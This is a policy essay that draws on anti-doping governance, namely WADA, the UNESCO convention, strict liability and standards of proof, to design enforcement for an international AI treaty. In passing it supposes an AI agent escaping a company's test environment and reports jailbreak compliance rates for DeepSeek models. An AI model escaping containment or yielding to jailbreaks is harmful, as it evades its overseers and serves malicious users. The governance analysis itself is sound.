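Governments support the anti-doping system through the International Convention against Doping in Sport, which UNESCO adopted in 2005. The convention obliges its 192 parties to adopt laws, regulations or administrative measures in line with the Code. Pavot explains that these duties are mainly obligations of means. A state must take appropriate steps, but it does not break the convention merely because athletes continue to dope.

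States report on their measures every two years. A conference of the parties examines the reports and adopts recommendations, but the convention has no sanction for non-compliance. In 2021, WADA's president, Witold Bańka, asked governments to create one (WADA 2021). Pavot says that several attempts to revise the convention since the Sochi scandal have failed, and that a group of experts is working on an additional protocol.

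WADA has stronger powers over the Code's signatories. It audits them, gives them a chance to correct problems and refers unresolved cases to a review committee, which can recommend that WADA's Executive Committee declare a signatory non-compliant. A signatory that disputes the allegation can have CAS decide.

Some of these cases are about governments. In 2023 WADA took South Africa's national anti-doping agency to CAS because South African legislation did not match the Code. eNCA reported that Russia's agency contested an allegation about Russian federal sports law. Neither agency could correct the violation, because only the legislature could change the law. WADA may therefore hold an agency responsible for a government's acts, even though the Code requires the agency to operate independently of that government.

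The consequences can still put pressure on the government. WADA has placed agencies under supervision, and in serious cases a country can lose the right to host events, or its athletes may have to compete without their flag and anthem, as Russian athletes did. These penalties work because the organisations that run the events have accepted the Code and must apply the rulings, and because governments want their flag at the Olympics, which has no good substitute.

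Athletes who did nothing wrong bear part of the burden. *Pathways to greater government accountability for breaches of their obligations* contrasts the strict regime for signatories with the small risk states face under international law. It notes that, with a few exceptions, the Russian state apparatus and its senior officials escaped consequences for the doping scheme.

Exclusion from international sport also becomes impractical when too many countries fall short. In early December, Bańka told Euronews (*WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect*, 2026) that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for the new Code.

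### The unpaid American dues

WADA gets half its funding from governments and half from the Olympic movement. The United States, normally the largest government contributor, has not paid since 2023.

The dispute began with 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, before the Tokyo Olympics. WADA accepted the Chinese anti-doping agency's explanation that traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen had caused the positive tests, and it did not appeal. The public learned of the case only in April 2024. Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor appointed by WADA, found no sign that it had favoured China, but American officials questioned his independence.

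*Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta* (Gupta, 2025) lists the six conditions that Gupta, as White House drug policy director, set for paying US dues to WADA. They included an independent audit and the withdrawal of litigation affecting USADA. WADA also had to permanently suspend its efforts to penalise governments that withhold dues and keep the United States on its Executive Committee. WADA refused to accept conditions on the dues, and Gupta withheld $3.6 million.

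The Trump administration continued the policy. Sport Mail's *WADA отклонило требование США об аудите* (2026) reports that a US funding law set aside $3.7 million for WADA in early 2026, on the condition that outside experts conduct an audit first. Bańka replied that the contribution was not conditional.

By late November 2026 the United States owed WADA $11,425,221 (Mile A Minute, *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026). The Olympic movement matches government contributions, so WADA may lose a second dollar for each one a government withholds. The missing American payment for 2026 cost WADA at most $7.9 million, about 15% of that year's budget. WADA has already cut research funding, left jobs vacant and postponed projects. Its risk committee now sees finances as the agency's biggest risk (Carveth, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, 2026).

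WADA has considered penalising governments that withhold money. Fox Mandal's *WADA proposes additions to the Anti-Doping Code on governments withholding funds* outlines a proposal to limit a country's ability to bid for major events. The Los Angeles Times' *WADA to weigh barring Trump, U.S. officials from L.A. Olympics* (2026) describes a draft with three levels of penalty, the most severe of which would exclude government representatives from world championships and the Olympics. Gupta asked how a Swiss foundation with a $50 million budget could stop a US president from attending an event in his own country.

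WADA said any such rule would not apply retroactively. It would therefore not cover the 2026 World Cup or the Games in Los Angeles and Salt Lake City, according to The Straits Times' *WADA refutes report it is mulling rule that could bar US officials* (2026). In March 2026 the Executive Committee sent the question to its September meeting and then to the Foundation Board, which makes the final decision.

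Canada's anti-doping agency had already argued that the Code should not penalise governments, partly because they are not signatories, and that such concerns belonged under the UNESCO convention (CCES, 2024). The objection is sound on grounds of consent, but it would leave WADA relying on a treaty with no penalties.

The United States has faced some consequences for withholding the money. It lost its seats on WADA's Foundation Board and Executive Committee in January 2025. In September 2026, despite American opposition, the Executive Committee unanimously approved a rule that removes the host country's anti-doping agency from planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at the Games. *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (相, 2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027, so the rule will apply in Los Angeles. American athletes have continued to compete.

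The strongest leverage over the United States in anti-doping may be a clause in the contract for the 2034 Winter Games. The International Olympic Committee added the clause when it awarded the Games to Salt Lake City, and can withdraw them if American authorities do not fully respect WADA's "supreme authority". American organisers accepted this because they wanted the Games. An AI treaty could likewise attach conditions to a benefit when a state asks for it, which is easier than imposing a penalty later.

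The treaty should also limit any one member's share of the budget and require a reserve large enough to cover several years of missing payments. It should not link one contributor's payment to another's, because this doubles the damage when a large member stops paying.

The American complaint about the swimmers' case has some merit, even though withholding the dues weakens anti-doping work, because a body that decides which cases to pursue should have to explain why it drops one. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes a new safeguard against such quiet decisions. An organisation must obtain a written opinion from an independent expert before it departs from the normal procedure for an adverse finding, including by dropping the case.

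Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) would require WADA to apply a public interest test to its discretionary decisions, as many prosecutors do. An AI treaty body should have to publish its reasons whenever it closes a case against a powerful member.

### What an AI treaty could withhold

WADA can rely on one scarce event that many athletes and states want to take part in. The closest precedent for AI may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.

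An AI treaty could use several benefits in a similar way:

- **Advanced chips.** A few companies in a few countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Losing access would badly hurt a country that imports its chips. It would hurt the United States much less, and American export controls already restrict China's access. A promise to relax those controls might influence China more than a threat to tighten them.
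- **Markets.** Members could refuse models from a developer whose government rejects a finding. This would matter most if large markets such as the European Union took part.
- **Recognition of tests.** A model that passed a treaty evaluation could be sold in every member state without further national tests. A suspended state's developers would lose this shortcut. The Council of Europe's anti-doping convention has a protocol under which a doping test conducted in one member state is valid in the others.
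- **Votes.** A state that ignored a ruling could lose its vote on test methods and thresholds, as the United States lost its say in WADA's rules.

Market access has a further weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the argument that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market. If so, excluding the developer from one market might improve its documents without changing the model. The paper also cites the opposing view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which makes it expensive to maintain a different version for each market. The treaty should therefore make access depend on safeguards that evaluators can test.

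Members should not withhold warnings about dangerous incidents from a suspended state. If an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, every government is safer when the others know how it happened.

**Graded exclusion could work against most states but is unlikely to be enough against the United States or China.** Each has a large home market and its own developers, and other members would lose a great deal by excluding either. Either state would obey a ruling mainly because the other might stop obeying if it did not. The treaty therefore needs to let each verify that the other has complied, and to give a state a way to return to compliance without admitting guilt.

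### Answering for a capability nobody intended

Developers often do not set out to give a model a particular dangerous ability. A model that gets better at programming may also get better at breaking into computers. Under the anti-doping principle of strict liability, the developer would be responsible for this ability, just as an athlete is responsible for a banned substance from a contaminated supplement.

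Sport already separates consequences that follow automatically from those that depend on blame. At the 2000 Olympics in Sydney, the Romanian gymnast Andreea Răducan, who was 16, tested positive for pseudoephedrine after her team doctor gave her a cold remedy. She lost her all-around gold medal, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the decision although nobody thought she had meant to cheat. The disqualification kept the result fair for the other gymnasts, and gymnastics officials did not add a ban, which would have punished her.

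The length of a ban depends on intent and fault. Bird & Bird sets out how the 2027 Code grades the standard penalty for substances such as steroids:

| What the athlete establishes | Ban |
|---|---|
| Neither the source nor a lack of intent | Four years |
| The source, and that taking it had nothing to do with sporting performance | Three years |
| The source, and that the violation was unintentional | Two years, with further reductions possible |
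| No source, but reliable scientific evidence that is incompatible with intentional use | Two years, in exceptional cases |
| No fault or negligence | None |

An AI treaty could divide its consequences in the same way. The duty to add safeguards would correspond to the loss of a result, and a penalty would correspond to the ban.

There are good reasons for a no-fault duty. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is equally dangerous whether or not its developer intended it to have that ability. Proving intent would take months, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The developer is also best placed to test the model and pay for safeguards.

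National laws rarely work this way. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in 20 jurisdictions (counting the European Union as one) that have no leading-edge developer. They found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with a system as on what a system can do. As a result, enforcement usually has to wait until someone has caused harm.

Strict liability also faces serious objections. Pavot notes that critics already see it as disproportionate for athletes. An athlete can avoid most risks by refusing supplements, but a developer cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce. However, a developer can test its model as often as it likes before release, while an athlete may be unable to tell that a meal was contaminated. A no-fault duty is therefore fairer to developers than to athletes, as long as it begins when the developer or an evaluator finds the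 ability.

A no-fault duty might also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would cost them money. The treaty would have to require testing and treat a refusal to test as a positive result, and it should exempt developers from penalties for abilities they report promptly.

Published weights raise the hardest objection, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that others have downloaded. The duty should fall on whoever controls a model and can still act. Before publishing weights, a developer should have to test what capabilities modest further training could bring out, because publication cannot be reversed.

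A protective duty can also become a punishment in practice. Ordering a company to stop all training for a year could cost it more than any fine. A duty remains protective only if it lasts no longer and is no broader than the danger requires. If a developer adds safeguards that work, the panel should not make the duty heavier because it disapproves of the developer's conduct.

Under the 2027 Code, if a later positive test comes only from the remains of a dose that already led to a violation, the athlete loses the affected results but gets no additional ban. A similar rule would be useful for AI, where a dangerous ability may appear in dozens of models descended from the same checkpoint. Each model needs safeguards, but the developer should face at most one penalty if they all inherited the ability from one mistake.

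The state's own liability needs a separate rule. Shahlaei (2024) analyses state-sponsored doping under the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. Under that law, a state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does. An obligation of means, like those in the UNESCO convention, requires effort rather than a particular result, so a government could point to its laws and inspections while a dangerous model stayed in use.

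A treaty should make a government strictly liable for ensuring that safeguards are in place, however the model acquired the ability. The government should face a penalty only if it helped to hide the ability, or failed to take reasonable steps to find it or to make the company comply.

### How certain a panel should be

A panel will rarely know for certain that a model has crossed a threshold. Let p be the probability that it has, given all the evidence. Let F be the harm from acting against a model that is below the threshold (a false alarm), and let M be the harm from failing to act against one that is above it (a miss).

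If the panel acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the panel should act only when p exceeds 90%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%.

Different responses have different costs, so one finding can justify some of them and not others. The ratios here are illustrative:

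| Response | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the model | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Require safeguards | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Stop further training | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Punish the developer | 9 : 1 | 90% |

In the last row, p is the probability that the developer deliberately or carelessly broke a rule, so a panel could be almost certain that a model is dangerous and still have no reason to punish anyone.

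The choice of ratio could determine whether a panel requires safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's lowest estimate of the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the lower side of METR's interval implies about an 80% chance that the true horizon exceeds eight hours. A panel that accepted this estimate would require safeguards under the 10% rule, but would do nothing under the 95% confidence that sport demands for threshold substances. This is only an illustration, because METR does not consider the estimate robust.

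If 95% is read as the probability that an accusation is true, it is the right standard only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio may be reasonable when the result is a four-year ban, but it would be hard to defend when the result is a requirement to add a filter to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Sport also requires stronger evidence for graver allegations, whereas a panel judging AI dangers should act on weaker evidence when the danger is graver. In the formula, a graver doping charge mainly raises F, because a wrongful conviction does more damage to the athlete, while a graver AI danger mainly raises M.

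Another argument for demanding stronger proof of grave allegations is that they are less likely to be true. In an English child protection case decided by the House of Lords in 1996, Lord Nicholls reasoned that the more serious an alleged event is, the less likely it is to have happened. In 2008 the same court said there was no necessary connection between seriousness and probability. This correction matters for AI because a dangerous ability that was improbable in last year's models may be quite likely in this year's. A panel should therefore estimate its probability from current evidence.

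The formula has a political weakness, because false alarms and misses would mostly harm different states. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks are global. Members without leading developers would tend to vote for low standards of proof, and the two main producers would tend to resist them. The treaty should therefore set the probability required for each response before anyone knows whose model will be disputed first.

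False alarms against states also carry a risk that does not arise with athletes, because a wrongly accused government may withdraw from the agreement. Suppose a false order to add safeguards causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 9, so the panel should act when the chance that the accusation is correct exceeds 10%. If each false alarm also carries a 2% chance that the state withdraws, and its withdrawal would cause the other members 100 units of harm, the expected harm of a false alarm rises to 3 and the standard rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. Members should be told of this reasoning, and negotiators should build it into the fixed standards. If panels applied it case by case, governments would gain an advantage by threatening to leave.

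### When governments test foreign models

Governments already test models from other countries without a treaty. AISI has tested American models such as Claude Mythos Preview, usually with the developer's cooperation. American officials have tested Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, which requires no cooperation.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they trailed American models, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks, and were easier to misuse. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

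Under a treaty, the scores on cyber tasks would be evidence about a model's capability, and the 94% figure would be evidence about its safeguards. A model below the capability threshold would not need the treaty's safeguards, even if users could easily bypass the ones it had.

The Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the centre, presented the results as evidence of American superiority. An accuser normally wants a high score, but a government trying to show that its own industry is ahead wants a low score for its rival. A low score would also clear the rival's model under a capability threshold, so national pride could lead an evaluator to miss a danger.

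Published weights help correct such bias, because a laboratory in a third country can repeat the test on an identical copy. DeepSeek could publish its own results in reply, but no international body could decide between the two sets of results. If a company keeps a model private, other countries cannot repeat the test without the company's permission.

Under a new Olympic rule, the host country's anti-doping agency will no longer select the athletes to be tested. This suggests that neither the accused government nor its main rival should select the model, the tasks or the evaluators. Experts from other member states could do this work. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their 20 jurisdictions had the power to act on their findings. Lacking that power would not disqualify these bodies under a treaty, because doping laboratories also report findings and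 leave other bodies to decide what follows.

### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

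Like the Code, the accord is signed by organisations that accept its rules directly. But the Code's signatories also accept CAS and know what they can lose. The accord has no tribunal, and a company that leaves it does not lose access to customers or chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary laboratory commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems. Such commitments could help a treaty by giving auditors experience inside the companies, but they cannot settle a disagreement between governments.

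The United States and China have started to talk directly about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

A government could use an incident channel to give first notice that it disputes another government's test. But the channel has no agreed thresholds or evaluators, and neither government has accepted a third party's ruling on its companies' models. A modest next step would be for both to test the same open-weight model under one protocol and compare results. The comparison would show whether their evaluators can agree when no duty depends on the answer, and a disagreement would harm neither side.
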